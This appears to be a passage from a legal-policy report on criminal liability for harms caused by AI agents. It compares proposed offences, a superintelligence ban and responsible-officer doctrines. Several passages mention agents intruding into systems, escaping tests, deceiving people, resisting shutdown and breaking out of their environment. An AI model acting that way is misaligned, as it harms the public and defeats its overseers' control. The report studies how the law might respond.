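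It would be safer for Congress to settle the matter itself. It could reserve prison for developers who knew of the danger and fell far below accepted practice, and leave "reason to know" and ordinary carelessness to civil penalties. The law would then need an accepted practice to refer to. Crowell & Moring describe a proposal by Representative Josh Gottheimer, the Stop Rogue AI Act, that would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write standards for using agents securely. These standards would be for organisations that use agents and might not help with building them.

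### Proposals in Canada, Italy and Florida

The table compares the two American offences with other proposals, including the company-only offence Slabe prefers. It gives the text of the GUARD Act as introduced.

| Proposal | Conduct | Mental element | Harm required | Who could be guilty | Maximum for an individual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act, operators | Running an agent that hacks | Knowledge of running it, and recklessness, probably the operator's | Damage or loss | Operators | Unclear |
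| AI Agent Accountability Act, developers | Omitting reasonable safeguards | Knowledge of hacking ability, or reason to know of it | Unclear | Developers | Unclear |
| Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act | Making a system available for use | Knowledge or recklessness | Serious injury or substantial property damage | Any person | Five years less a day |
| Italy's Law 132/2025 | Omitting or failing to update safety measures | Intent or negligence | Concrete danger | Those who produce, market or professionally use AI | Left to a later decree |
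| Florida proposal | Helping a crime happen through an AI system | Intent, under the existing statute | A crime or an attempt | Owners, controllers, distributors and those who profit | That of the underlying crime, under the existing statute |
| GUARD Act | Designing or offering a dangerous chatbot | Knowledge or recklessness | None beyond the risk | Any person | Fine of $100,000 |
| Slabe's offence | Developing and deploying a harmful system | None for the prosecutor to prove | Harm above a set threshold | Companies | None |

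Canada's government proposed the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, which lapsed when the parliamentary session ended in January 2025. The Act would have punished recklessness more severely than carelessness. A company or person that broke its regulatory duties, for instance by not assessing or reducing a system's risks, could be fined but not imprisoned, and could avoid conviction by proving due diligence. A person could be imprisoned for making a system available while knowing that its use was likely to cause serious harm, or being reckless about this, but only if the harm occurred.

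Even the maximum sentence of five years less a day was chosen carefully, because Canadians have a constitutional right to a jury trial when the maximum is five years or more. But the prison offence applied to making a system available for use, so it would probably not have covered an agent that escaped from its developer's own tests, a possibility that was easy to overlook in 2022.

Italy's Law 132/2025, in force since October 10, 2025, instructs the government to create crimes for people who fail to adopt or update safety measures when producing, marketing or professionally using AI systems. The crimes would cover negligence as well as intent. They would require a concrete danger to life, to public or individual safety, or to national security, but not actual injury. The law also requires the government to consider how much control a person had over the system, which should protect an engineer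 who warned her managers but was overruled.

These are instructions for legislation. The government had twelve months to issue the decree, and until one takes effect there is no offence to charge and no maximum sentence.

A Florida proposal from September 2026 would apply the state's law on aiding crimes to AI. Under that law, anyone who aids or counsels a crime is guilty of it as a principal. The proposal would judge an AI system on its words and actions and extend liability to its owners, controllers, distributors and those who profit from it, according to the trade publication Forkast. If a chatbot gave a murderer useful advice, these people might therefore be liable for murder.

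A human helper is guilty in Florida only if she intends the crime to happen. Under the proposal, courts would have to find that intent in the chatbot, or do without it, before convicting people who may never have seen the conversation. "Those who profit" is also a very large group that, read literally, includes a junior engineer who owns some shares. Applied to individuals, this would be the harshest proposal in the table, since someone whose only fault was a weak filter could receive a murderer's sentence.

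### Existing state crimes

Prosecutors may not need a new statute in every state. Many states already punish reckless endangerment, which means recklessly putting someone in danger of death or serious injury, even if no one is harmed. The offence applies to any individual. It would fit the case of an officer who released an agent after reading that it attacked hospitals in tests, but it would not cover a break-in that exposed only files and passwords.

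The Model Penal Code also contains a little-used offence of "risking catastrophe", and Pennsylvania has enacted a version with a maximum sentence of seven years. The Code defines a catastrophe as widespread injury or damage from an explosion, a flood, poison gas, a "harmful or destructive force or substance" or similar means. A prosecutor could argue that an uncontrolled AI agent in a power grid fits this definition. The argument is strained, because the drafters had physical forces in mind and courts read criminal statutes narrowly, but a court might still accept it if an agent had blacked out a city in winter.

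Like other crimes of recklessness, these do not cover an officer who never asked about the risk and so was unaware of it. They are also state crimes, and state prosecutors would need access to the developer's records and expert help to interpret them. Just Security notes that the unpredictability of generative AI arguably protects developers from charges that require knowledge or wilfulness. It offers less protection against charges of recklessness, because someone who knows that she cannot predict her product's behaviour knows of a risk, and the dispute is then over whether she was justified in taking it.

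### The academic case for new crimes

*Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), by the legal scholars Ryan Abbott and Alexander Sarch, considered how the law should respond when an AI system causes harm that would be criminal if a human had caused it, but no human had the required state of mind. Abbott and Sarch thought the AI system itself could in principle be convicted, but that the drawbacks for criminal law would outweigh the benefits. They preferred modest extensions of the laws that apply to people, including new negligence crimes for improperly designing, testing or operating AI, together with wider civil liability.

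A crime of reckless or careless development would let a court examine decisions made before the harm occurred. If a company's AI agent were involved in an attack on a hospital, a prosecutor would ask whether the chief technology officer had tested the agent properly, rather than whether she had foreseen the attack. This answers the objection that nobody intended the harm, because the charge would be based on the decision to skip testing.

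Proper testing is hard to define in hindsight. Slabe recounts that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed intrusions by their own agents in the summer of 2026. When three leading companies make similar mistakes within a few months, a defendant can say that she did what her competitors did. Civil courts do not have to accept that excuse. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court found tugboats unfit for sea because they had no working radios, although few tug owners had yet provided them. But imprisoning the tug company's manager would have needed a stronger justification than making the company pay for lost cargo. The case for a negligence crime should become stronger as developers learn from these incidents and agree on basic precautions.

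Another question is whether the law should punish recklessness before it causes harm. The political philosopher Catriona McKinnon argued in *Endangering Humanity* (2017) for an international crime of "postericide", which a person commits by intentional or reckless conduct "fit to bring about the extinction of humanity". The conduct would be criminal even if extinction did not follow, since no court would be left to try the crime if it did. McKinnon's argument is not specific to AI, but it fits the fear that AI could cause human extinction. International criminal courts try individuals, not companies, so the people in charge would face prosecution.

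It might be surprisingly easy to prove that an AI executive was aware of the danger, because several heads of AI companies have warned publicly that their technology could threaten humanity's existence. But they would reply that the risk was justified because less careful people would build the same systems if they stopped. A court would then have to estimate both the chance of extinction and the effect of one company's restraint. Experts disagree widely about the first and can do little better than guess at the second. It is hard to see how a prosecutor could prove either beyond reasonable doubt, so postericide is more useful for expressing how grave the wrong would be than as a charge anyone could bring soon.

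Representative Ro Khanna plans a bill with some of the same ambition, the Human Control Over AI Act. According to Crowell & Moring's summary of news reports, the bill would treat the deployment of AI models that destroy civilian populations as a crime against humanity. Unlike postericide, this crime would require the disaster to have happened. The bill would also impose criminal penalties on AI company employees who disable technical safeguards. This provision is much more practical, because prosecutors can use logs to establish whether somebody switched off a safeguard, without having to predict human extinction. The word "employees" also makes it clearer than "developers" that the penalties would fall on individuals. It covers both the engineer who turns off the safeguard and the manager who told her to. A fair version would have to exempt authorised tests, in which researchers often remove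 safeguards on purpose.

### Slabe's company-only offence

Slabe proposes an offence that would apply to the company but not to its staff. The prosecutor would have to prove that the company developed and deployed an AI system whose conduct caused harm above a threshold set by statute. Deployment would include internal use, which closes the gap in the Canadian bill. To avoid conviction, the company would then have to prove that it took precautions and exercised due diligence. Slabe therefore calls this a negligence offence in substance, with the burden of persuasion reversed.

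Slabe's model is section 199 of Britain's Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023. Under that section, a large organisation is guilty if an employee or other associate commits fraud to benefit it, unless it proves that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. The British offence requires a human fraudster, whom prosecutors can charge separately. Because Slabe's offence starts from the conduct of an AI system instead, there might be no individual to charge after a conviction.

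Slabe gives several reasons for preferring this to the other way of holding companies criminally liable, Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system's conduct as the firm's own. Under Diamantis's proposal, a careful developer could be as guilty as a negligent one, because precautions would not affect guilt. Courts would also have to infer a state of mind from patterns of harmful conduct, which are complex and expensive to investigate. Under Slabe's proposal, a prosecutor would need to show only harm and its connection to the company's system, and would not have to fit the agent's behaviour to a crime written for humans.

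He also rejects strict criminal liability. He argues that convicting a company that could prove it did everything right would weaken the condemnation a conviction should express, and would deter valuable work. Strict liability usually applies to activities with a narrow benefit, such as transporting nuclear waste, and the benefits of AI are much broader. He expects few convictions in any case and hopes mainly to change how companies behave.

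Slabe's offence has an advantage over the developer's offence in the Hawley–Murphy bill because it makes the company, which holds the evidence, prove that its safeguards were reasonable. The company knows which tests it ran, who read the results and why it released the agent. A prosecutor who had to prove the safeguards unreasonable would have to rely on the company's files and would often need its engineers to explain them. Under Slabe's version, the company has to defend its safeguards in open court if it wants an acquittal. However, his offence applies only to a company that both developed and deployed the system. It would not cover a bank that recklessly ran another firm's agent, though the operator's offence would.

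Slabe does not argue that individuals should be immune. He mentions that he led the introduction of workplace manslaughter offences in Australia, which expose company officers to up to 25 years in prison when negligence causes a worker's death. A legislature could add a similar offence for officers of frontier developers, but it should not copy Slabe's reversed burden of proof, under which a defendant who was as likely to have been careful as careless would lose. That may be tolerable when the penalty is a fine on a company. In *R v Davies* (2002), the English Court of Appeal accepted a reversed burden in a workplace safety case partly because the offence did not then carry a prison sentence. When an officer could go to prison, the prosecutor should have to prove carelessness.

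## Crimes of building a forbidden or unlicensed system

A legislature can avoid arguments about carelessness by making it a crime to build a certain thing at all. Under US law, for example, anyone who knowingly makes the smallpox virus without government authority faces at least 25 years in prison, even if the laboratory is flawless and the virus never escapes. The prosecutor has to prove what the defendant made and that she knew what it was. Licensing offences work in much the same way, except that the crime is building without permission.

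A law against building forbidden AI systems must define which systems are forbidden. Congress defined the smallpox virus partly by its genes, so a derivative counts if it contains more than 85% of the original sequence. Nobody has a comparable test for when an AI system is too capable to be allowed.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23, 2026. They had announced it on September 3, and some news stories from that day wrongly describe it as already introduced.

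The bill would permanently ban building or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI systems, which *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes as those trained using 10^25 or more operations. The pause would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. Companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

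According to the sponsors' press release, reproduced in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a person who tried to break or get around these rules could get up to 20 years in prison. A company that did so would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. On that description, an engineer who ran an ordinary large training job during the pause would face the same maximum sentence as one who built a superintelligence. The bill may distinguish between them, since the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) says the 20-year maximum applies "in some cases".

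The bill has almost no chance in the current Congress and, like the Hawley–Murphy bill, will lapse in January 2027. Its sponsors want Democrats to make it a priority if they control both chambers, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. But President Trump would presumably veto it, since he told the United Nations that week, "We will only encourage superintelligence".

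### What the bill forbids

The sponsors changed their definition of superintelligence between announcing the bill and introducing it. The earlier definition, in Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system whose abilities "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. That definition might have banned products already on sale. NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it could be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence.

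By September 23 a system had to exceed human performance across *most* domains. That is a higher bar, but it doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with. Beating the average adult at most written tasks is much easier than beating the best specialist in most fields. Somebody would also have to decide what a domain is and how to count them.

A system can also qualify if it can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. The early version mentioned "overthrowing or undermining" the US government as a way of doing this, while the press release mentions only overthrowing it. The narrower wording is useful because a good propaganda tool might undermine a government. No laboratory can test directly for the ability to disempower humanity. It can test for component skills, such as hacking or resisting shutdown, but experts then have to judge whether a system with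 those skills could disempower humanity.

Casar said the bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which Roll Call lists as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. If building such a system carried 20 years in prison, the crime would cover far more than superintelligence, since chatbots have already deceived people in tests. The sponsors' documents suggest a milder approach. Stan reports that their summary treats self-modification as a warning sign, and the press release says the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities. A regulator can supervise that removal only if the model already exists, so the drafters probably did not mean to imprison everyone who had worked on one, and the penalty clause should make that explicit.

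### The comparison with nuclear weapons

The press release calls the 20-year maximum "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". This is only roughly true. Under the Atomic Energy Act, someone who knowingly takes part in developing an atomic weapon faces 25 years to life in prison. Wilfully running a reactor without a licence carries up to ten years, unless the offender meant to harm the United States or help a foreign country. The closest match is a separate statute that allows up to 20 years for helping a foreign terrorist power's nuclear weapons programme. The sponsors' proposed maximum is therefore below the minimum for building a bomb but twice the usual maximum for a licensing offence, and their bill appears to apply it to both kinds of conduct.

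The bill and the Atomic Energy Act differ more in how they define what is forbidden than in the prison terms they set. The Act defines an atomic weapon as a device whose principal purpose is to be a weapon, a prototype or a test device, so people who build one know what it is for. A frontier developer trains a general-purpose model to write software and answer questions, and further training of the same kind may produce the forbidden system. Bomb-makers also need enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments can license and measure long before anyone has a weapon. The nearest equivalent in AI is computing power, so the comparison with nuclear weapons supports the bill's pause and charters better than a ban based on capability.

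### Officers, engineers and investors

According to the press release, "no person or entity" may develop or deploy a superintelligence. NDTV interpreted the penalty as covering executives "and others involved" in development. That reading is natural because an engineer who writes the training code develops the system in the ordinary sense. A chief executive who orders the work probably develops it too, and if a court disagreed, prosecutors could charge her with conspiracy or with aiding the engineers.

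Investors would generally be less exposed to criminal liability than a developer's staff. Someone who buys shares in a large technology company does not develop its models and would rarely have the intent required of an accomplice. A venture capitalist who paid for a particular training run after reading that its goal was superintelligence would be at much greater risk of prosecution.

### What a defendant would have to know

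The sponsors' summaries do not specify a mental element. If the final text did not either, courts would probably supply one, as the US Supreme Court did in *Staples v. United States* (1994). Harold Staples owned a rifle modified to fire automatically, which legally made it a machine gun that he had to register. He said it had never fired automatically for him. The statute did not mention knowledge, but the Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew about the features that made the rifle a machine gun, partly because the penalty was severe, at up to ten years in prison.

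By the same reasoning, an engineer could be guilty without knowing that Congress had banned superintelligence, but only if she knew that her system outperformed humans in most domains. She usually cannot know this while the model is still training. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error will fall as they add computing power, but they are much worse at predicting which skills will appear. SB 1047's pre-training certificate ran into the same difficulty. A model may also become more capable after training, when engineers give it better tools or more time to work on each problem.

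The ban would therefore work best against people who keep or release a system after tests have shown what it can do. That would still be useful, but the sponsors fear systems that escape human control, and a system could escape before the tests were finished.

Attempt liability would close part of this gap. Under federal law, a person attempts a crime if she intends to commit it and takes a substantial step towards it. An engineer trying to build a superintelligence could therefore be guilty even if her model falls short of one. Evidence of this intent may be easy to find. Meta has named a division Superintelligence Labs, and the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever co-founded a company called Safe Superintelligence.

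But attempt liability could treat two engineers differently for identical work on the same training run. If one expects the run to produce a superintelligence, and the other thinks the word is marketing and expects a better coding assistant, only the first has the necessary intent. The rule would also encourage staff to sound sceptical in writing. Using the word "superintelligence" may also soon be weaker evidence of intent, because Trump has ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its documents. An email about "our superintelligence work" might then refer to ordinary AI software.

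A defendant could also argue that the definition is too vague to enforce. In *Kolender v. Lawson* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a California law that required people stopped by the police to produce "credible and reliable" identification, because the law left officers to decide what met that standard. The phrase "most domains" in the definition would give prosecutors similar freedom to decide which systems it covers.

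### Drawing a line that people can see in advance

The bill's 10^25 threshold for the pause avoids most of these problems, because engineers can calculate a training run's size before they start it. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second in a well-run training job. Ten thousand H100s perform 4 × 10^18 per second, so they reach 10^25 operations after about 29 days. Someone who books that many chips for six weeks therefore knows the run will exceed the threshold. A technician who replaces broken cables may not know this, and under *Staples* she should be safe from conviction.

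The threshold is a poor measure of danger. It is a tenth of the one in SB 1047, and the research group Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above it by mid-2025. The European Union uses the same threshold, but crossing it brings extra duties for the developer rather than prison. A compute limit can also miss dangerous systems. *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated that techniques applied after training, such as teaching a model to use tools, often improved results on a given task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. Some matched more than a twentyfold increase. Developers also learn to train equally good models with less computing power, so a legislature that wrote a threshold into law would have to keep lowering it. It would also have to define which computation counts,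 or a company could stay below the limit by splitting a run into parts or using a large existing model to teach a small one.

Sanders has also proposed restricting construction. A March draft from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) would impose a moratorium on new AI data centres, which it defines by their buildings, equipment and fixtures such as server racks. A builder would almost certainly know that she was building a data centre. However, a moratorium on construction would not restrict what companies train in their existing data centres.

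Under a licensing law, staff can check whether their employer has a licence. Under the Sanders bill, for example, an engineer could ask to see her employer's charter before she started work. But a licensing law must still define who needs a licence, and a bad definition again leaves staff unsure whether their work is legal. New York's Advanced Artificial Intelligence Licensing Act, which Assemblymember Clyde Vanel introduced in 2023 and the legislature did not pass, would have required a licence for "high-risk" advanced systems, including those capable of significantly harming people's emotional, financial or privacy interests. That definition could cover a dating app, whose developers might not have realised that they needed a licence.

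The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, handled this better in its model bill of April 2024, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill sorted AI systems into levels of concern, partly by the computing power used in training, and required permits from a new federal agency for the more worrying ones. It provided for criminal as well as civil liability. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, combines a ban on superintelligence with licences for training large models and for running large computing clusters. It also proposes narrower bans, including on AI systems that improve other AI systems and on systems that can break out of their environment. These bans are easier to apply than one on superintelligence, because an engineer generally knows whether she has assigned an AI agent to redesign its successor, though she may not know whether a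 system can break out until it does.

A chartered company could follow its approved plan and still produce a model that exceeds humans in most domains. The charter would not make that model legal. The sponsors evidently expect that a superintelligence might be built, since the press release mentions that the department would supervise "the destruction of artificial superintelligence". Staff who discover such a model need a strong reason to report it. The law should therefore protect anyone who stops work and tells the department promptly, and reserve prison for those who carry on.

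The clearest warning is a written government order telling a named company to stop a particular run. The Center for AI Policy's bill would have allowed its new agency to issue such orders in an emergency. The Commerce Department already does something similar in export control, where it can notify a company by letter that a product needs a licence. In August 2022 it told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell two of its most advanced chips to China. An individual who wilfully violates the export-control statute can get up to 20 years in prison, which makes the statute a better precedent for the Sanders penalty than the law on atomic weapons. An engineer who has read an order and continues the run cannot claim to have misjudged the model. But officials can only stop runs they learn about in time.

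The fairest version of the Sanders bill would combine these lines. Prison would depend on facts that staff can check, namely the size of the run, the lack of a charter or the government's order. The department would use the broad definition of superintelligence to decide which projects to refuse or stop, but nobody would go to prison just for a mistaken forecast of capability. The drawback is that a company could build something terrible within its charter without committing this crime, and prosecutors would have to rely on recklessness offences.

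### Junior staff and the power to refuse

Prosecutors could charge junior staff more easily under a ban on building than for a false certificate or a reckless release. Only an officer signs the certificate, and usually only a few managers approve the release, but dozens or hundreds of people build the model. Under a ban, the prosecutor does not have to show that an engineer had any authority, that she took an unjustifiable risk or that anyone was hurt. The company's records of who changed which code would prove much of the case. The engineer may be easier to convict than the chief executive, because she understands the test results better.

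Some of the people the bill would expose to liability support it. The Los Angeles Times quotes endorsements from Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher in OpenAI's Safety Systems group, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

Supporters can argue that a clear ban also protects such employees, because it gives them grounds for refusing that managers have to take seriously. Today an engineer who thinks a training run is too dangerous can resign, but the company will replace her. If the run were a crime, her replacement and the manager who asked for it would also face prison. California, where several frontier developers have their headquarters, already prohibits employers from retaliating against employees who refuse to take part in an activity that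 would violate a state or federal statute.

That protection for employees who refuse illegal work depends on the offence being clearly defined. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a California appeals court held that the employee must show that the activity would have broken the law, and that a reasonable belief is not enough. An engineer who refuses to start a run because her employer has no charter can easily prove that the run would have been illegal. If she refuses because the model might turn out to be superintelligent, she has to prove a forecast about a system that may never have been built, against testimony from her former employer's experts.

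## Duties that attach to senior managers

An engineer asked to start a training run knows which decision is hers, but the executives who set her deadline and budget may never work on the run, sign a certificate or read a test result. Some laws can still hold these executives liable based on the posts they hold. The prosecutor or regulator identifies who was in charge of the part of the business that failed and asks whether that person did enough to prevent the failure.

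### The responsible officer doctrine

Under the responsible officer doctrine, a manager can be guilty of a violation that she did not take part in or know about. The doctrine comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them. Two of its shipments had false or misleading labels, and a third contained an adulterated drug. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, "any person" who ships such drugs commits a misdemeanour, and the prosecutor does not have to prove that the person knew anything was wrong.

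The jury convicted Dotterweich but could not reach a verdict on the company. An appeals court overturned his conviction because it thought only the company counted as the "person" who had shipped the drugs. The Supreme Court restored the conviction by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a company can act only through people, so everyone with a "responsible share" in the shipment was guilty. It admitted that this could be hard on someone who had no idea of the violation, but said that people in the drug business could at least find out what the law required, while their customers were helpless.

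In United States v. Dotterweich (1943), the Supreme Court majority declined to define which employees have a responsible share in a violation of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, and trusted prosecutors, judges and juries to decide. Justice Frank Murphy dissented, arguing that the Act never mentioned company officers and that a legislature should say unequivocally if it means to punish people for something they neither did nor knew about.

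John Park's case tested the doctrine in a much larger company. Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees, 874 shops and 16 warehouses. In April 1970 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) wrote to him about rodents in the Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 the FDA found rat and mouse droppings in the Baltimore warehouse, and in January 1972 it wrote to him again. Park consulted the company's vice president for legal affairs, who told him that the head of the Baltimore division was investigating and would correct the problem. In March the warehouse was cleaner but still had rodents. Acme pleaded guilty. Park went to trial and testified that he could not have done anything more constructive, but the jury convicted him on all five counts and the judge fined him $50 for each.

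The U.S. Supreme Court, in *United States v. Park* (1975), upheld the convictions by six votes to three. It read the Act as requiring the prosecutor to prove that the officer's position gave her the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and that she failed to do so. Her title alone is not enough to convict her. She can argue that she was "powerless" to prevent the violation if she produces some evidence of this, but the prosecutor must still prove beyond reasonable doubt that she had the power.

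Park never asked the judge to instruct the jury on the defence of powerlessness, which would probably have failed. The Court remarked that even if no president could control daily conditions in 874 shops, he might be able to enforce basic hygiene in 16 warehouses. Park had also received warning in the 1970 letter that he could not rely on his subordinates, because largely the same people were responsible for hygiene in both cities.

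It is still unclear whether this is strict liability. The Court demanded "the highest standard of foresight and vigilance" from officers, but not the "objectively impossible". Justice Potter Stewart thought the majority had described a negligence standard. He agreed with it but dissented because the trial judge had not explained it to the jury.

### Prison for the egg producers

The distinction between strict liability and negligence became more important when a judge sent two officers to prison. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa company with five million laying hens, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. Some tests of the hens and barns found salmonella from 2006, and positive results became more frequent until 2010, when the company's eggs made an estimated 56,000 people ill. Inspectors found rodents in the laying areas and, in one building, manure piled to the rafters.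 Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour, and prosecutors accepted that neither had known the eggs were contaminated. The judge fined each of them $100,000 and sentenced them to three months in prison and, according to Katten's *DeCoster Rehearing Denied Food and Beverage Company Executives Face Risks of Prosecution*, a year of supervised release.

In *United States v. DeCoster* (2016), the Eighth Circuit upheld Jack and Peter DeCoster's prison sentences by two votes to one. Slabe describes Dotterweich and Park as officers convicted for what their employees had done, but the appeals court said an officer is liable for her own failure. Jack had decided which barns to test, and Peter had coordinated much of the rodent control. They had eliminated salmonella from their farms in Maine by following consultants' advice, but did not carry out the same advice effectively in Iowa.

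One of the two judges in the majority agreed to the DeCosters' prison sentences only because the trial judge had found them negligent. The dissenting judge would not have allowed prison without a guilty mind, and noted that Dotterweich was sentenced to $1,500 in fines and 60 days' probation, and Park to only $250 in fines. So two of the three judges seriously doubted that the Constitution allows imprisoning an officer who was not negligent. Such an officer might still be fined under *Park*.

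### Extending the doctrine to AI

Courts have rarely applied the doctrine outside public welfare laws, partly because few other crimes fit it. The officer is guilty of the same offence as the company, so it must be an offence that a person can commit without a guilty mind. Most serious federal crimes require knowledge or intent, and a chief executive does not acquire her subordinate's knowledge just by having authority over him. The Eighth Circuit also accepted convictions without a guilty mind only if the penalty is "relatively small", the conviction does not gravely damage the defendant's reputation, and Congress intended the result. It considered a maximum of one year in prison small enough, and cited another court's ruling that a felony with a maximum of two years was not.

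The doctrine exists because the public cannot protect itself, and that reason applies quite well to AI. A hospital cannot inspect the training of an agent that attacks its network, just as a shopper cannot see salmonella inside an egg. For a legislature that wanted to extend the doctrine to AI, the main difficulty would be drafting the law.

To make senior managers criminally liable, a legislature would first have to create an offence, because the enacted frontier AI laws provide only for civil penalties. The legislature could, for example, make it a misdemeanour for a frontier developer to release an agent without running the tests in its own published safety framework.

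The statute should then say that it applies to officers, which would answer Murphy's objection. Congress did this in the Clean Water Act, where the criminal penalties apply to "any responsible corporate officer". The statute should require at least negligence if the AI offence carries a prison sentence, and recklessness or knowledge if the maximum sentence is more than a year.

Drafters would also have to decide what powerlessness means when nobody fully understands the product. A chief technology officer could truthfully say that no known method guarantees that an AI agent will never attack an outside system. Salmonella is also a constant risk on large egg farms, but the DeCosters could have tested their eggs or kept them off the market. By the same reasoning, a court would ask whether the chief technology officer could have postponed the release or limited the agent's network access, and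 she usually could have. A head of safety overruled by her chief executive probably could not have, and should be acquitted if she had objected.

### How Britain regulates bank managers

In *Park*, the prosecution had to read out a company bylaw to show what the chief executive was responsible for. British banks have to define their senior managers' responsibilities in advance, under the Senior Managers and Certification Regime. Parliament passed the regime in 2013, after a financial crisis in which regulators had struggled to penalise executives who could blame another department or a committee. It has applied to banks since March 2016 and to most other financial firms since December 2019. The Financial Conduct Authority and the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority enforce it.

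The regulators list senior management functions, including chief executive, chief risk officer, head of internal audit and chief operations officer. A bank needs their approval before it appoints anyone to these posts, and they can refuse a candidate who is dishonest or incompetent.

The bank submits each application with a statement of responsibilities, which describes the parts of the business the candidate will manage. The regulators also prescribe certain responsibilities that every bank must assign to someone. The bank must then draw up a map showing how all the statements fit together. If a payment system fails, two executives therefore cannot easily claim that each thought the other was in charge of it.

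Each senior manager has a duty to take reasonable steps to prevent or stop regulatory breaches in the activities she is responsible for. If the bank breaks a requirement, the regulator can act against the responsible manager, but it must prove that she did not do what someone in her position could reasonably have done. Parliament had originally put the burden of proof on the manager, but it dropped that rule in 2016 before it applied to anyone.

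A manager who fails in this duty can face a public reprimand, an unlimited fine, suspension or a ban from working in finance, but not prison. A separate crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison, covers a senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail. The prosecutor must prove that the manager knew of the risk and that her conduct fell far below what could reasonably be expected.

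The certification part of the regime covers less senior employees who could still do significant harm, such as traders. The bank itself must certify every year that they are fit for their jobs. Most staff must also follow basic conduct rules, including a duty to act with integrity, but only senior managers are responsible for other people's breaches in their area.

A failed computer project at the bank TSB shows what reasonable steps can involve. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new system, and many customers could not use them. The Prudential Regulation Authority fined the bank's chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 in 2023. He had relied on the main supplier's assurances that it was ready, without making sure the supplier had properly checked its own subcontractors.

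The regulator penalised Abarca despite his honest reliance on his supplier, because it asked whether that reliance was reasonable. Honest belief is a defence to perjury. The reasonableness standard suits a frontier developer's officers better than perjury does, since nearly everything they know about a model comes from other people's tests. Whether the regime has made bankers more careful is disputed.

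### Managers of online platforms and Chinese networks

Britain has applied some of these ideas to technology companies. Under the Online Safety Act 2023, the regulator Ofcom can demand information from an online platform or search engine and require it to name a senior manager who can ensure that it complies with the demand. If the company gives false answers or destroys documents, for example, the named manager also commits an offence, punishable by up to two years in prison, if she failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this.

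A company that breaches its safety duties under the Act commits a crime only if it then disobeys an order from Ofcom to take specific steps. If the company disobeys certain orders on child safety without a reasonable excuse, it commits an offence, and so does any officer who consented to the disobedience or whose neglect caused it. These officers have a written warning, as an engineer would if their employer had been ordered to stop a training run. The information offence would probably be easier to copy for frontier AI, because a regulator can learn little about an unreleased model except from its developer.

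China's rules also cover staff below senior management. Amendments to its Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 1, 2026, allow fines of up to 1 million yuan (about $140,000) on individuals when a network operator neglects its security duties with especially serious consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions. The company can be fined up to 10 million yuan. The personal fines apply to managers and other staff who are "directly responsible", which could include the engineer who misconfigured a server. The amended law also promotes AI research and calls for closer monitoring of AI risks, but the fines are for breaching network security duties, not for building a dangerous model.

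### Proposals for AI executives

Giorgos Tsetis, co-founder of the hair supplement company Nutrafol, wants AI executives to face the kind of personal responsibility that he says kept him awake at night. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026) argues that company fines become "just another line item", whereas an executive who is personally exposed makes sure she hears about problems early. His experience is directly relevant because supplements come under the same Act as Park's warehouses, but it is only one executive's account of his own conduct.

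His proposal for AI is narrower than the rule in *Park*. He would penalise leaders only if they release systems they know pose serious risks, underfund their safety teams or ignore their warnings, or hide problems from regulators and the public. He leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal. The clause on funding is the most original, because it covers a chief executive who never approves a release but leaves the testing team too small to do its job. It would be hard to apply without some standard for how much testing is enough.

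Tsetis discloses that he invests in Anthropic and xAI. Stricter liability could slow both companies and reduce the value of his shares, which makes his support for it more credible. But he also expects accountability to build consumer trust and help the industry succeed, and the penalties would fall on executives, not on investors.

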